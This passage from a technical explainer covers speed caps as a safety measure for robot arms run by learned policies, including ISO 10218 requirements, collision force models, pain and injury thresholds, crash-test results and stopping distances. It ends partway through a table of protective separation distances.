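# Speed limits as a safety measure for robots that learn from data

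## What a speed cap is and why learned robots are given one

A speed cap is an upper limit on how fast a robot, or a specified part of it, may move, whatever its controller commands. Factories have long used speed caps to protect people who work within reach of industrial arms. The caps are now also used on robots that learn their behaviour from data, because these robots can move in ways that neither their designers nor the people nearby foresaw.

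Suppose a robot arm with a learned controller is packing boxes at a bench beside a person. Someone leaves a shiny roll of tape on the bench. The camera image now resembles nothing in the controller's training data, and the arm swings sideways towards the person's hand, 300 mm away. At 1.5 m/s, the gripper reaches the hand in 0.2 seconds, which leaves the person almost no time to pull back. If an engineer has capped the gripper's speed at 250 mm/s, it takes 1.2 seconds to get there and, for the same moving mass, hits with one thirty-sixth of the kinetic energy. The arm still moves towards the wrong place, because the cap limits its speed without correcting the controller.

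### How a robot learns to move

The controller in this example is a policy, a learned function that turns what the robot senses into movement commands. It can be written as a = π(o), where o is the current observation (camera images, joint angles, perhaps an instruction) and a is the action. A conventional industrial arm repeats a programmed path thousands of times, so a safety engineer can watch one cycle and know where the arm will be in the next. A policy instead computes each movement from recent observations, often many times a second, so a change in the scene can change the motion.

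In imitation learning, a person steers the robot through the task while a computer records the observations and matching commands as a demonstration. Training then adjusts the policy until its output for each recorded observation is close to the command the person gave. Many of these policies output an action chunk, a short series of future commands generated at once, and the robot carries out some or all of it before the policy computes the next. Chunks tend to make the motion smoother, but while carrying one out, the robot is acting on an old image of the scene. During a one-second chunk, a tool moving at 1.5 m/s can travel 1.5 m before a new image has any effect, compared with 25 cm at 250 mm/s.

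Reinforcement learning trains a policy without a teacher. The policy tries out movements, usually in a simulator, and a program scores the results with a number called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring movements more likely. A reward for finishing quickly tends to produce fast motion, and if the reward doesn't penalize a kind of harm, nothing in training discourages it.

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot movements. Its developers usually start from a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot demonstrations. It accepts far more kinds of request than a policy built for one task, so it also receives far more inputs that nobody has tried.

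None of these methods guarantees anything about a single movement. Training lowers the average error on data like the training data, and a success rate of 99 per cent describes only the conditions of the test. In the remaining 1 per cent the arm may stall harmlessly or it may lunge, and both count equally as failures. If an arm completes 300 independent trials without a dangerous movement, the usual statistical bound (three divided by the number of trials, at 95 per cent confidence) still allows a true rate of one dangerous movement per hundred trials. The bound holds only if the trials resemble the place where the arm will work.

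One mistake can also lead to more. Suppose an imitation policy makes an error with probability ε at each step, and that the first error puts the robot in a situation absent from the demonstrations, where it makes an error at every later step. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is about εt, so the expected number of bad steps in a task of T steps is about εT²/2, compared with εT if errors were independent. With ε at one in ten thousand and T at 500, that is 12.5 bad steps instead of 0.05. This is a pessimistic case, because real policies often recover, particularly if the demonstrations include corrections. But it explains how a policy that copies its teacher almost perfectly on recorded data can still drift off course on a real bench.

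The lunge may simply result from a sudden jump in the target position. Many policies output target positions, and a lower-level controller drives the joints towards each one as fast as its settings permit. If the target jumps 40 cm between two commands a twentieth of a second apart, the implied speed is 8 m/s. The motors cannot reach that speed, so they run as fast as they can.

An engineer can assess a programmed arm by going through its path, but nobody can list in advance the movements that a learned policy will make. A speed cap is appealing because it applies to every movement, whether or not anyone foresaw it. An outsider can also check the cap by measuring the robot's speed, without understanding the policy.

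### What exactly the cap applies to

"The robot's speed" is ambiguous, because an arm has many moving parts. Engineers often cap tool speed, the speed of the hand or tool through space, which the controller calculates for a particular point. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, the 2025 edition of the international standard for industrial arms (ISO 10218-1), calls this the tool centre point and defines it relative to the surface on which the tool is mounted. The point's position is a setting that can be wrong, for example if a technician fits a longer gripper and forgets to update it. If the wrist turns at 1 radian per second and the point is still set 100 mm from the wrist's axis, the controller calculates a speed of 100 mm/s, while the real fingertip, 300 mm from the axis, moves at 300 mm/s.

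A limit on the tool's speed also does not limit how fast the elbow moves. An arm with seven joints can swing its elbow while holding its hand still, as a person can with a palm flat on a table. Someone standing beside the arm may be closer to the elbow than to the hand.

A cap on joint speed covers every joint, but how fast the arm moves through space then depends on its posture. A shoulder that turns at 0.5 radians per second moves a hand 0.8 m away at 400 mm/s, and a hand 0.3 m away at 150 mm/s. To keep the outstretched hand under 250 mm/s with a joint cap alone, an engineer must limit the shoulder to about 0.31 radians per second, or less if other joints can add to the motion. That limit makes the arm needlessly slow when it is folded.

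On a mobile manipulator, an arm on a driven base, the base's speed can add to the arm's. A tool moving at 250 mm/s relative to a base rolling at 500 mm/s can reach a bystander at 750 mm/s. A cap can also account for mass by limiting momentum, which is speed multiplied by effective mass (the mass the robot presents in a collision, which varies with posture and direction). Two kilograms at 250 mm/s and ten kilograms at 50 mm/s both have a momentum of 0.5 kg·m/s, so under a momentum cap the arm would have to slow down when it picks up something heavy.

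Other kinds of limit address hazards that a speed cap does not. A force limit bounds how hard the arm pushes. Without one, a strong arm moving at 10 mm/s can still crush a finger against a table. An acceleration limit bounds how abruptly the speed changes, but the arm can still reach any speed if it has enough room. Workspace limits keep the arm out of a region. Task limits rule out certain jobs or objects, such as knives or pans of boiling water, which are dangerous even at very low speeds. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), which deals with complete installations, has separate clauses on limiting motion and on monitoring speed, and an annex of limits for contact with the body.

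### Where 250 mm/s comes from

The best-known speed cap in robotics is 250 mm/s, less than a fifth of walking pace. It comes from the manual teaching of industrial robots, in which a programmer stepped inside the fence and used a hand-held control box to move the arm from point to point at close range. Accidents in the early 1980s clustered in teaching, testing and maintenance. *Examining Robot Safety Standards*, from the American automation trade association A3, explains that the guard door may usually stay open in teach mode, provided the robot runs at reduced speed and the programmer uses an enabling device, a hand-held switch that permits motion only while the programmer holds it.

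Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, set out a rationale for slow speed during maintenance. By then an American industry subcommittee had collected reports of 33 robot injuries or incidents. Etherton treated the time to stop as the sum of the person's time to perceive, decide and move, the controller's delay and the braking time. The aim was for an arm that began an unexpected slow movement to stop before it could crush a programmer against a fixed object. Etherton suggested 25 cm per second as a speed that gave people time to recognise a hazard and react. If the delays totalled one second, the arm would travel roughly 25 cm before stopping. The paper also reviewed standards for slow speed, so the number may well be older than the paper. American practice used the term "slow speed", and A3's *News About Changes in Robot Standards* records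 the change to "reduced speed" in the international standard.

A learned policy poses a hazard close to the one Etherton studied, a slow movement that nobody expected. But the programmer in that work knew the machine, was watching it and had a switch in hand, while someone packing boxes beside a learned robot may be looking elsewhere with both hands full. The same 250 mm/s limit gives that person less protection.

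The 2025 edition requires a "reduced speed" safety function, according to the entry reproduced in *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by Matthias Umbreit, who sits on ISO's robotics committee. The function holds the speed to a value chosen for the application, which may not exceed 250 mm/s. The integrator, the firm that builds the arm into a working installation, may choose a lower value. Both parts of the standard became harmonised standards under the EU's Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer who follows them is presumed to conform with the legal requirements they cover.

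### Whether the limit binds robots that work beside people

"Mandatory" in that entry means that the installation must have the function, but does not specify whether it must be active whenever a person is within reach. In *Reduced-speed in collaborative mode*, a thread on the user forum of the arm maker Universal Robots, one user quoted clause 5.5.6.1 of Part 2, which describes a function where "the speed of accessible moving parts shall be no greater than 250mm/s". The user reasoned that an unfenced arm has accessible moving parts, so the limit would seem to apply to every collaborative application, meaning one in which a person and a robot share a workspace.

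The first reply read the clause as a definition, under which the limit applies only to an integrator who relies on reduced speed to reduce a risk, and a risk assessment may find higher speeds acceptable. Another user reported many unfenced applications running at up to 650–700 mm/s. One, a palletising arm with a padded gripper, ran at 650 mm/s after a safety engineer had deliberately triggered faults and measured the impact force. That user had not yet seen the 2025 edition.

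The permissive reading fits the rest of the standard better. Part 2 has one annex on speed and separation monitoring, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the nearest person, and another on limits for contact. Both annexes would matter much less if no arm near a person could exceed 250 mm/s. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), from Italy's workplace insurance institute, also treats collaborative work as a matter for risk assessment, in which the integrator sets the robot's limits so that contact stays below the applicable thresholds. It mentions no blanket speed limit. *Changes to ISO 10218* (Taczała, 2025), a commentary by a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, gives slowing down near an operator as an example of an optional function. All of this supports the permissive reading, though none of it is a ruling from the committee. If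 that reading is right, a learned arm that works beside people at 250 mm/s generally does so because somebody chose that speed, and that choice needs a justification beyond the standard.

### Two classes of robot

The 2025 edition uses the same number to help sort robots into two new classes. According to Ferraro and colleagues, a Class I robot must have a moving mass of 10 kg or less, a maximum tool speed of 250 mm/s or less, and a maximum force of 50 N or less. That force is below the onset of pain for every body area in the study behind the figure. All other robots are Class II. The safety functions of Class I robots have a lower reliability requirement, performance level b, where Class II normally needs level d.

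An arm's class depends on its maximum capability without help from its control or safety functions. A powerful arm that software holds to 250 mm/s therefore stays in Class II, and it needs the more reliable kind of safety function to enforce that limit. Training a policy to move gently does not qualify the arm for the lighter requirements. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with staff of a control-system maker about the draft, states that the speed of a Class II robot must also be under safe monitoring in manual mode.

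IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of robots to fall into Class II rather than Class I. The weight of a moving base counts towards the 10 kg limit, so most mobile robots will exceed it. Taczała sees uses for Class I in laboratories, electronics assembly, teaching and research. The speed test also has a gap because it covers only the tool centre point, while the reduced-speed clause covers all accessible moving parts, including the elbow.

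### Robots outside the standard

ISO 10218 does not cover many of the robots that developers most want to run on learned policies. Both parts of the standard exclude consumer products and service robots in places the public can access. They apply to industrial environments, which ISO defines as workplaces where the public has restricted access or is not reasonably expected. This includes laboratories, so the standard can cover an arm in a robot-learning laboratory but not the same arm running the same policy in somebody's kitchen. Neither part covers the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, so a mobile manipulator in a warehouse needs additional rules for its base.

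Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482. The current edition, from 2014, covers personal care robots. BSI, the British standards body, says it needs revision because there was little experience with service robots in real use when it was written, and the drafters gave too little attention to the hazards of particular types. The replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, also covers professional and commercial use and bases its requirements on the conditions of physical contact between robot and person. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025 and lists the new edition as not yet published.

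Humanoids fall between the two standards. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports a talk by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, on a new standards project, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots that must balance actively and can fall over when they lose power, however many legs they have. The project was approved in May 2025, and publication is planned for around May 2028. If a fixed arm exceeds its speed limit, a safety circuit can stop it and cut the power, and the arm stays where it is, but a two-legged robot that loses power in mid-stride may fall on the person the limit was meant to protect.

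## How speed determines the harm of a collision

The early case for 250 mm/s was based on how long a programmer needs to react and stop the arm. It didn't include an estimate of how hard the arm hits if nobody stops it. Engineers who design for contact start from the force that a body part can take and work back to a speed. Their method comes from ISO/TS 15066, ISO's 2016 technical specification on shared workspaces. The method applies to power and force limiting, the mode of shared work in which a robot may touch people if force and pressure stay below set limits. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that Annex M of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 keeps the specification's limits unchanged.

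### Two masses and a spring

The model treats a collision as two masses on a straight line: the robot's effective mass, m_R, and the effective mass of the struck body part, m_H. A spring of stiffness k between them represents the tissue that gives way on contact. The robot arrives at speed v and the body part is at rest. If the person is also moving, v is the relative speed of the two. A speed cap limits only the robot's contribution to v, so someone who leans quickly towards a slow robot can still be hit hard.

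Once the two touch, the spring slows the robot and pushes the body part away until both move at one common speed, v*. The spring is then at its shortest and the force on the tissue is at its peak. No outside force acts on the pair in the model, so their momentum stays the same:

m_R v = (m_R + m_H) v*, which gives v* = m_R v / (m_R + m_H)

The kinetic energy was ½ m_R v² before contact and is ½ (m_R + m_H) v*² at the peak. Substituting for v* and subtracting gives the energy that has gone missing:

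½ m_R v² − ½ (m_R + m_H) v*² = ½ m v², where m = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The quantity m is the reduced mass of robot and body part, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two. The missing energy is in the spring. A spring under force F stores F²/(2k), so F²/(2k) = ½ m v², and the peak force is F = v √(k m). If F is the largest force that the body part may take, the robot must arrive no faster than

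v = F / √(k m)

Peak force therefore rises in proportion to speed, while energy rises with the square of speed. For the arm that lunges at a person's hand, slowing from 1.5 m/s to 250 mm/s cuts the energy to one thirty-sixth but the force only to one sixth. Force is the relevant measure here because the specification states its limits as forces and pressures. Mass affects peak force less than speed does, because force rises only with the square root of mass.

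Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call the resulting speed limit severely conservative. One of their reasons is that the specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not spring apart, whereas real impacts have some bounce. The derivation above, which follows Zanella and colleagues, shows that bounce does not affect the limit, because the force peaks at the moment of greatest compression, before any rebound begins. Benzi and colleagues' other main objection, to how the specification estimates the robot's mass, is stronger, as explained below.

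### A small arm and a face

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's table of body values, which lists a maximum force of 65 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 4.4 kg for the face. Zanella and colleagues apply the model to the Franka Panda, a light research arm with seven joints, and give its effective mass as 5.545 kg without a gripper or a load.

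The reduced mass is 5.545 × 4.4 / (5.545 + 4.4), or 2.45 kg. With k at 75,000 N/m, √(k m) is 429, and dividing 65 by 429 gives a speed limit of 0.15 m/s.

That limit applies to free contact, in which the head can recoil. In clamped contact, the head is against a wall or table and cannot move away. It then behaves like a body part of infinite mass, so the reduced mass equals the robot's full 5.545 kg. This makes √(k m) 645 and lowers the limit to 0.10 m/s. Zanella and colleagues report the same two figures.

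Both limits are well below 250 mm/s. At that speed, the model predicts a peak force on the face of 107 N in free contact and 161 N in clamped contact, against the permitted 65 N. The arm would meet the face limit in free contact at 250 mm/s only if its effective mass were about 1.1 kg, a fifth of the Panda's. A cap of 250 mm/s is therefore too high, by the standard's pain limit, for a small arm that might touch someone's face. At 65 N the spring has shortened by less than a millimetre and holds only about 0.03 joules.

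The same formula gives very different speeds for other parts of the body. The speeds in this table are for the Panda's 5.545 kg, calculated from the values Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce. The free-contact column uses twice the listed force, except for the face and skull, for reasons the next part of the section explains.

| Body region | Force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Free contact (m/s) | Clamped contact (m/s) |
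|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 150 | 4.4 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Neck | 150 | 50 | 1.2 | 1.35 | 0.28 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 40 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.34 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.39 | 0.22 |
| Lower leg | 130 | 60 | 75 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

This arm can hit a hand in mid-air at well over 1 m/s before the model predicts pain, because the hand is light and the impact pushes it away. The limit for the same hand flat on the bench is 220 mm/s, so a cap of 250 mm/s is slightly too high. If a robot cannot detect which body part it might hit, its limit has to be set for the face, which reduces its speed by more than half.

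The clamped column is stricter than the specification. ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permitted force when a body part might be trapped, but its formula still uses the body part's mass as if that part could recoil. For a trapped hand, the specification's method allows about 0.69 m/s, compared with 0.22 m/s under the stricter calculation. Zanella and colleagues recommend the stricter calculation wherever trapping is possible and warn that the specification's method may understate the risk. They find that the two differ most for the neck, arms and hands. The difference matters for robots that work at benches, where a hand often has a hard surface under it.

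Both versions of the model cover only the energy that the arm brings to the collision and leave out the motors. The motors of a real arm can keep pushing after it has trapped a hand, so clamped contact also needs a force limit.

### What changes when the robot is much heavier

The KUKA KR500, a 2,350 kg industrial arm, had an effective mass of 1,870 kg in a set of crash tests described below, more than 300 times the Panda's. Yet its speed limit near a face in free contact is 0.11 m/s, only a quarter below the Panda's. This is because the reduced mass can never exceed the head's 4.4 kg, however heavy the robot is. Beyond a certain point, extra robot mass hardly changes the peak force, because the collision already accelerates the head to nearly the robot's full speed.

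Clamping removes that ceiling on the reduced mass, which becomes the robot's entire 1,870 kg, and the speed limit for the face falls to 5.5 mm/s. A plant that runs such a machine near people therefore gains much more by removing places where somebody could get trapped than by slightly reducing the speed.

When the person is free to move, a heavy robot loses only a small part of its kinetic energy before the force peaks. Zanella and colleagues point out that the remainder can throw the person into a second movement. The formula does not account for anything the person then hits.

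### Limits that come from pain

The force limits in the table come largely from a University of Mainz study reported in 2014. The researchers used a standard procedure to press on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, and recorded the force and pressure at which each place began to hurt. Zanella and colleagues also trace the limits to earlier recommendations from Germany's statutory accident insurers, which set force levels for a low risk of minor injury.

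These measurements concern slow, sustained pressing. A robot that bumps into someone delivers most of its force within a few hundredths of a second, and people tolerate more force for so short a time. ISO/TS 15066 therefore doubles the limits for contact that lasts less than half a second, except on the face, skull and forehead. Doubling the force limit also doubles the permitted speed, since the two are proportional. This explains why trapping a hand reduces the permitted speed much more than trapping a head does. Neither can recoil when trapped, but the hand also loses the doubled limit, which never applied to the head.

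The factor of two is a rough conversion from pressing to hitting, and researchers have since begun to measure impacts on volunteers directly. Zanella and colleagues single out three of these studies. Moon Young Park and colleagues (2019) examined how contact area and pressure distribution affect pain in collisions with robots. Doyeon Han and colleagues (2022) distinguished the onset of pain from the most that a person can bear, and gave a statistical range for each body region instead of a single number. In 2024 Han's group ran controlled impacts and measured the force at which volunteers felt pain. Zanella and colleagues consider such data a better match for collisions than limits derived from slow pressing. ISO/TS 15066 describes its limits as provisional because they rest on a restricted set of experiments, but the 2025 standard adopted them unchanged.

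### What the crash tests found

Other researchers have asked at what speed a robot injures somebody. *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2007) reports robot collisions at a standard car crash-test facility belonging to the German automobile club ADAC. The three engineers, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), believed they were the first to test robot collisions at such a facility. They studied unexpected frontal blows from a rigid, blunt object and left out sharp edges.

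In the tests described in *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009), DLR's 14 kg lightweight arm struck a crash-test dummy at commanded speeds of 0.2, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m/s. The engineers chose a posture that combined high speed with a large effective mass, about 4 kg, and fitted a 1 kg impactor to the end of the arm. Sensors in the dummy recorded accelerations, forces and chest deflection 20,000 times a second. The automobile club used these measurements to calculate the usual injury scores for the head, neck and chest. Even at 2 m/s, every score fell in the lowest quarter of the band that European car testers label "very low" injury. Blunt impacts on one human volunteer also suggested that such collisions cause very little injury.

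*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, reports the team's next tests, in which three industrial arms weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg struck a simpler stand-in for the dummy's head. The main score was the head injury criterion, which car testers calculate from the acceleration of the head. At equal speeds, the two heavier arms scored almost the same, although one weighed ten times as much as the other. This matches the ceiling predicted from the reduced mass. Even when the heaviest arm, the KR500, hit at 3.7 m/s, the score implied only a 3.6 per cent chance of serious injury. The lightest industrial arm scored lower than DLR's own arm because its tool sat on a flange designed to break away, so only 1.4 kg of metal took part in the impact.

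These results do not rule out broken facial bones, because a broken cheekbone barely raises the score on the head injury criterion. Car testers developed the criterion to separate life-threatening injuries from the rest in crashes that usually begin at 10 m/s. The contact forces in the robot tests were close to those that break bones in the face, so the team simulated fractures separately. With a heavy robot, a speed between 0.5 and 1.0 m/s was enough to break every face and skull bone they modelled except the frontal bone behind the forehead, which generally withstood about 2 m/s. Arms with an effective mass below 5 kg could move considerably faster before causing fractures, though at 2 m/s even they could break the upper jaw.

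Clamping made everything worse. The team simulated each robot hitting a trapped upper jaw at 2 m/s and braking as hard as it could on contact. They took 660 N as the force that breaks this bone and put its stiffness at around 100,000 N/m. With those values, the two-mass formula reproduces most of their results closely:

| Robot | Effective mass (kg) | Simulated force at 2 m/s (kN) | Force from v √(k m) (kN) |
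|---|---|---|---|
| DLR lightweight arm | about 4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| KUKA KR3 | 12 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| KUKA KR6 | 67 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| KUKA KR500 | 1,870 | 23.6 | 27.3 |

All four break the jaw. At 1 m/s, the lightweight arm produced 0.6 kN, just under the fracture force. In simulations of a trapped chest at 2 m/s, the lightweight arm compressed the chest by 14 mm and caused no injury. The KR500 compressed it by more than 220 mm, which corresponds to the most severe grade on the injury scale.

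The agreement makes it reasonable to use the formula to estimate forces at 250 mm/s. A Panda that traps someone's upper jaw at that speed would reach about 190 N, which hurts but is far from breaking the bone. An arm with an effective mass of about 70 kg would reach the full 660 N, so a cap of 250 mm/s would not prevent a fracture if an arm that large trapped a head. These estimates are rough because bones vary and the formula ignores the motors.

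The force peak in the dummy tests lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds, and Haddadin and colleagues concluded that no collision detection system reacts fast enough to soften a fast, rigid blow. The speed at impact determines most of the outcome, which is a strong argument for capping it in advance. Soft padding also helped. But speed hardly matters when a nearly straight arm traps a head, because an arm in that posture has great leverage, like a person locking an elbow to push a car. In the team's analysis, a slow-moving rigid arm could break the upper jaw starting from more than 27 cm short of full extension. Collision detection set to 5 per cent of the maximum joint torque shrank that danger zone to about 2 cm, and a limit on the workspace could remove it.

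### Pain or injury as the yardstick

The 2006 edition of ISO 10218 allowed people and robots to work together if the robot's tool stayed below 250 mm/s, its power below 80 W, or its static force below 150 N. Haddadin and colleagues called these requirements unnecessarily restrictive. Under the pain model, however, 250 mm/s is too fast for contact with the face. Both positions are consistent with the evidence, because a blow can hurt at a small fraction of the speed at which it causes serious injury.

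The objection that pain is not injury is therefore correct, but it doesn't settle which of the two a cap should prevent. Zanella and colleagues defend basing a limit on pain because data on mild injury are lacking. Injury research draws mostly on dead bodies, dummies and reconstructed accidents, which provide information about fractures but little about when living tissue starts to suffer mild damage. Pain begins below that point, so a robot that stays under the pain limit should also avoid the mild injuries that nobody has measured well.

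An alternative is to limit the energy transferred to the body, basing the limit on the energy needed to break bone or tear tissue. These thresholds vary less from person to person than pain thresholds do. But Zanella and colleagues give the example of a needle that causes sharp pain and a foam ball that delivers the same energy but causes little or no pain. An energy limit based on fractures would also allow many collisions that cause bruises.

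The choice between a pain limit and an injury limit should depend partly on how often the robot touches people. If a robot brushes against a worker several times a shift, the worker has good reason to insist on the pain limit. If a lunge might occur once in several years, there is a case for a limit that allows pain but prevents injury, which would permit a higher speed. That case is harder to make for a learned policy, because it depends on knowing how rare the lunge is.

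### The mass that the robot presents

The 5.545 kg in the Panda example comes from a shortcut in ISO/TS 15066, which takes half the mass of the robot's moving parts and adds the load. It gives one number for every posture and every direction. A more accurate method asks how strongly the arm resists a push at a particular point. If u is the direction of the push, J the matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of that point, and M the matrix that describes the arm's inertia about its joints, then

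effective mass = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

The arm's effective mass is small for a push across a bent arm, which moves easily, and large for a push along an almost straight arm, because the joints can barely give way in that direction.

Zanella and colleagues calculated this mass for a Panda at points on a 5 cm grid throughout its workspace, in 20 directions at each point. The average speed limit for the face in free contact was 0.217 m/s, compared with 0.15 m/s under the shortcut. For the chest, the shortcut gave only 57 per cent of the average limit. Benzi and colleagues are therefore right that the shortcut usually overestimates the mass and slows the robot more than necessary. But even the higher average limit for the face is below 250 mm/s.

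But in some postures the shortcut underestimates the mass and permits too high a speed. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments by Robin Jeanne Kirschner and colleagues (2021), who found that the shortcut was overly cautious in many cases but missed a hazard in some configurations. Nobody can list in advance the postures that a learned policy will use, so a fixed speed cap needs a margin for the worst one. The alternative is a controller that recalculates the mass as the arm moves.

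Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that uses the motors to make the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter. In simulations of a three-joint arm and a Panda, the permitted speeds were higher with this controller. The arm's actual mass does not change, so the controller helps only to the extent that the arm can respond before the force peaks. In the model of the face example, that happens about 9 milliseconds after the first touch.

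### Contact area and edges

How well a force limit protects people depends heavily on the area over which the force spreads. Pressure is force divided by area, so the same 65 N can be tolerable from a padded surface and painful from the corner of a bracket. According to Zanella and colleagues, the force values in the specification are based on a contact area of no more than 1 cm². They calculate that an area of 2 cm² would permit twice the speed, but this holds only if pressure, rather than total force, causes the pain.

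The reverse case, in which the contact area shrinks after the speed cap is set, is more worrying for a robot whose policy decides what to pick up. Manufacturers round off the arm, but the integrator may add a gripper with narrow metal fingers, and the gripper may pick up a screwdriver. Each step reduces the contact area and therefore the safe speed. A task limit can rule out knives. For blunter objects, an engineer can at least test the smallest contact area that the robot is likely to present and set the cap for that.

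### Whose body the limits describe

The Mainz participants were healthy adults, so they represent many factory workers fairly well but are a poor match for a household with a toddler and a grandparent. Children's heads are also closer to table height, where a robot arm does much of its work, so a household robot may need the face limit where a factory would plan for contact with a person's chest or arm.

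*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) argues that acceptable limits depend on the user and the setting. In one of its examples, a robot working near the head or airway of a premature infant would need evidence about that kind of patient. The paper calls for developers to state which users, tasks and kinds of contact a safety claim covers. A home robot maker that quotes the limits from ISO/TS 15066 can claim, at most, that they are the best available figures for adults. Lowering the cap adds a margin for more fragile people, but without measurements nobody can say whether the margin is big enough.

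### Allegations about a humanoid

Impact forces are also at issue in a lawsuit against Figure AI, an American company that develops humanoid robots for factories and homes. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that the company fired him for raising safety concerns. He also alleges that in internal impact tests, the company's F.02 model produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

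The complaint also describes a malfunction in which a robot struck a steel refrigerator door. Futurism gives the depth of the resulting gash as a quarter of an inch and adds that the robot narrowly missed an employee, while Robotics and Automation News puts the depth at three-quarters of an inch. Figure AI replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods which it would discredit in court, as reported by Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*

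The press accounts do not give the limb's speed, its effective mass or the shape of the surface that made contact, so outsiders cannot check the claim against the collision model. If the alleged force were accurate and the model applied, the limb would have to move at less than half the tested speed to stay below the fracture force, and far more slowly to stay below the pain limit.

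## How speed determines the time left to react and stop

The collision model begins at the moment of contact. A lower speed can also prevent contact, because the robot travels a shorter distance before someone or something stops it. The benefit depends on how quickly anyone notices the wrong movement, how hard the arm can brake and how close the person is.

### Stopping distance

A robot that starts to move the wrong way keeps going until something triggers a stop, and only then begins to slow down. If v is its speed, t the delay before braking begins and a the deceleration, it travels

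d = v t + v²/(2a)

The table assumes an arm that brakes at 5 m/s². It compares an automatic system that starts braking after 0.1 seconds with a person who takes one second to notice the movement and press a stop button.

| Speed | Automatic stop, 0.1 s delay | Human stop, 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 3 cm | 26 cm |
| 1.0 m/s | 20 cm | 110 cm |

Slowing the arm to a quarter of its speed cuts its stopping distance more than sixfold when the stop is automatic, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. When a person triggers the stop, the distance falls only slightly more than fourfold, because the arm covers almost all of it before the brakes engage.

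In the packing example, the gripper lunges at a hand 30 cm away. At 1.5 m/s, even the automatic stop needs 37.5 cm to halt the gripper, so it hits the hand at nearly 0.9 m/s. At 250 mm/s, the automatic stop halts the gripper 27 cm from the hand, and the person who takes one second to react stops it about 4 cm away.

An automatic stop needs a trigger. *Safe Stopping Distance*, part of a Mitsubishi manual, gives a delay of about 7.1 milliseconds between the stop command that follows a detected error and the start of deceleration. But if a policy moves the arm smoothly to the wrong place, below the speed cap, the controller has no error to detect. The stop then has to wait until a sensor detects the person or the arm detects contact, which usually takes much longer than 7 milliseconds.

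A robot arm's stopping time and distance depend on its speed, its load and how far it is extended. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance When Safeguard is Open* gives graphs for each of these at one third, two thirds and all of its maximum. For a programmed path, an engineer can look up the worst point on the path. For a learned policy, it is sensible to use the worst combination of load and extension that the arm can reach.

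For the Panda, the research arm from the collision examples, Joseph, Pickard and colleagues (2020), in *Online velocity constraint adaptation for safe and efficient human-robot workspace sharing*, calculated stopping times from the manufacturer's published joint limits. They assumed the worst case, in which a joint is still speeding up when the stop begins and the controller must first reverse its acceleration. The stopping time is then

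t_stop = ω/α + 2.5 α/j

where ω is the joint's speed, α its maximum acceleration and j its maximum jerk, the rate at which acceleration can change. The slowest joint to stop is the second, at the shoulder, which turns at up to 2.175 radians per second and has limits of 7.5 rad/s² and 3,750 rad/s³. It needs 0.29 + 0.005 = 0.295 seconds.

If the hand is 0.8 m from that joint, 7.5 rad/s² corresponds to 6 m/s² at the hand, slightly more than the 5 m/s² assumed above. Braking alone then takes under 1 cm from 0.25 m/s and about 9 cm from 1.0 m/s. These distances are calculated from published limits, which Joseph and colleagues assume hold throughout the workspace. A measured stop with a heavy load could be longer.

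### The protective separation distance

People also move towards robots. ISO/TS 15066 therefore defines a protective separation distance, the gap at which the robot must begin to stop if it is to be at rest before the person reaches it. In simplified notation,

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

The person walks at speed v_h throughout the response time T_r and the braking time T_s. The robot continues at speed v_r during the response time, then travels a distance B while braking. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Joseph and colleagues use the specification's value for the person's speed, 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.

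The table uses that walking speed, the automatic stop from the first example, and an illustrative total of 20 cm for C and Z.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 0.25 m/s | Robot at 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel, v_h (T_r + T_s) | 24 cm | 48 cm |
| Robot's travel before braking, v_r T_r | 2.5 cm | 10 cm |
| Robot's travel while braking, B | 0.6 cm | 10 cm |
| Reach and measurement errors, C + Z | 20 cm | 20 cm |
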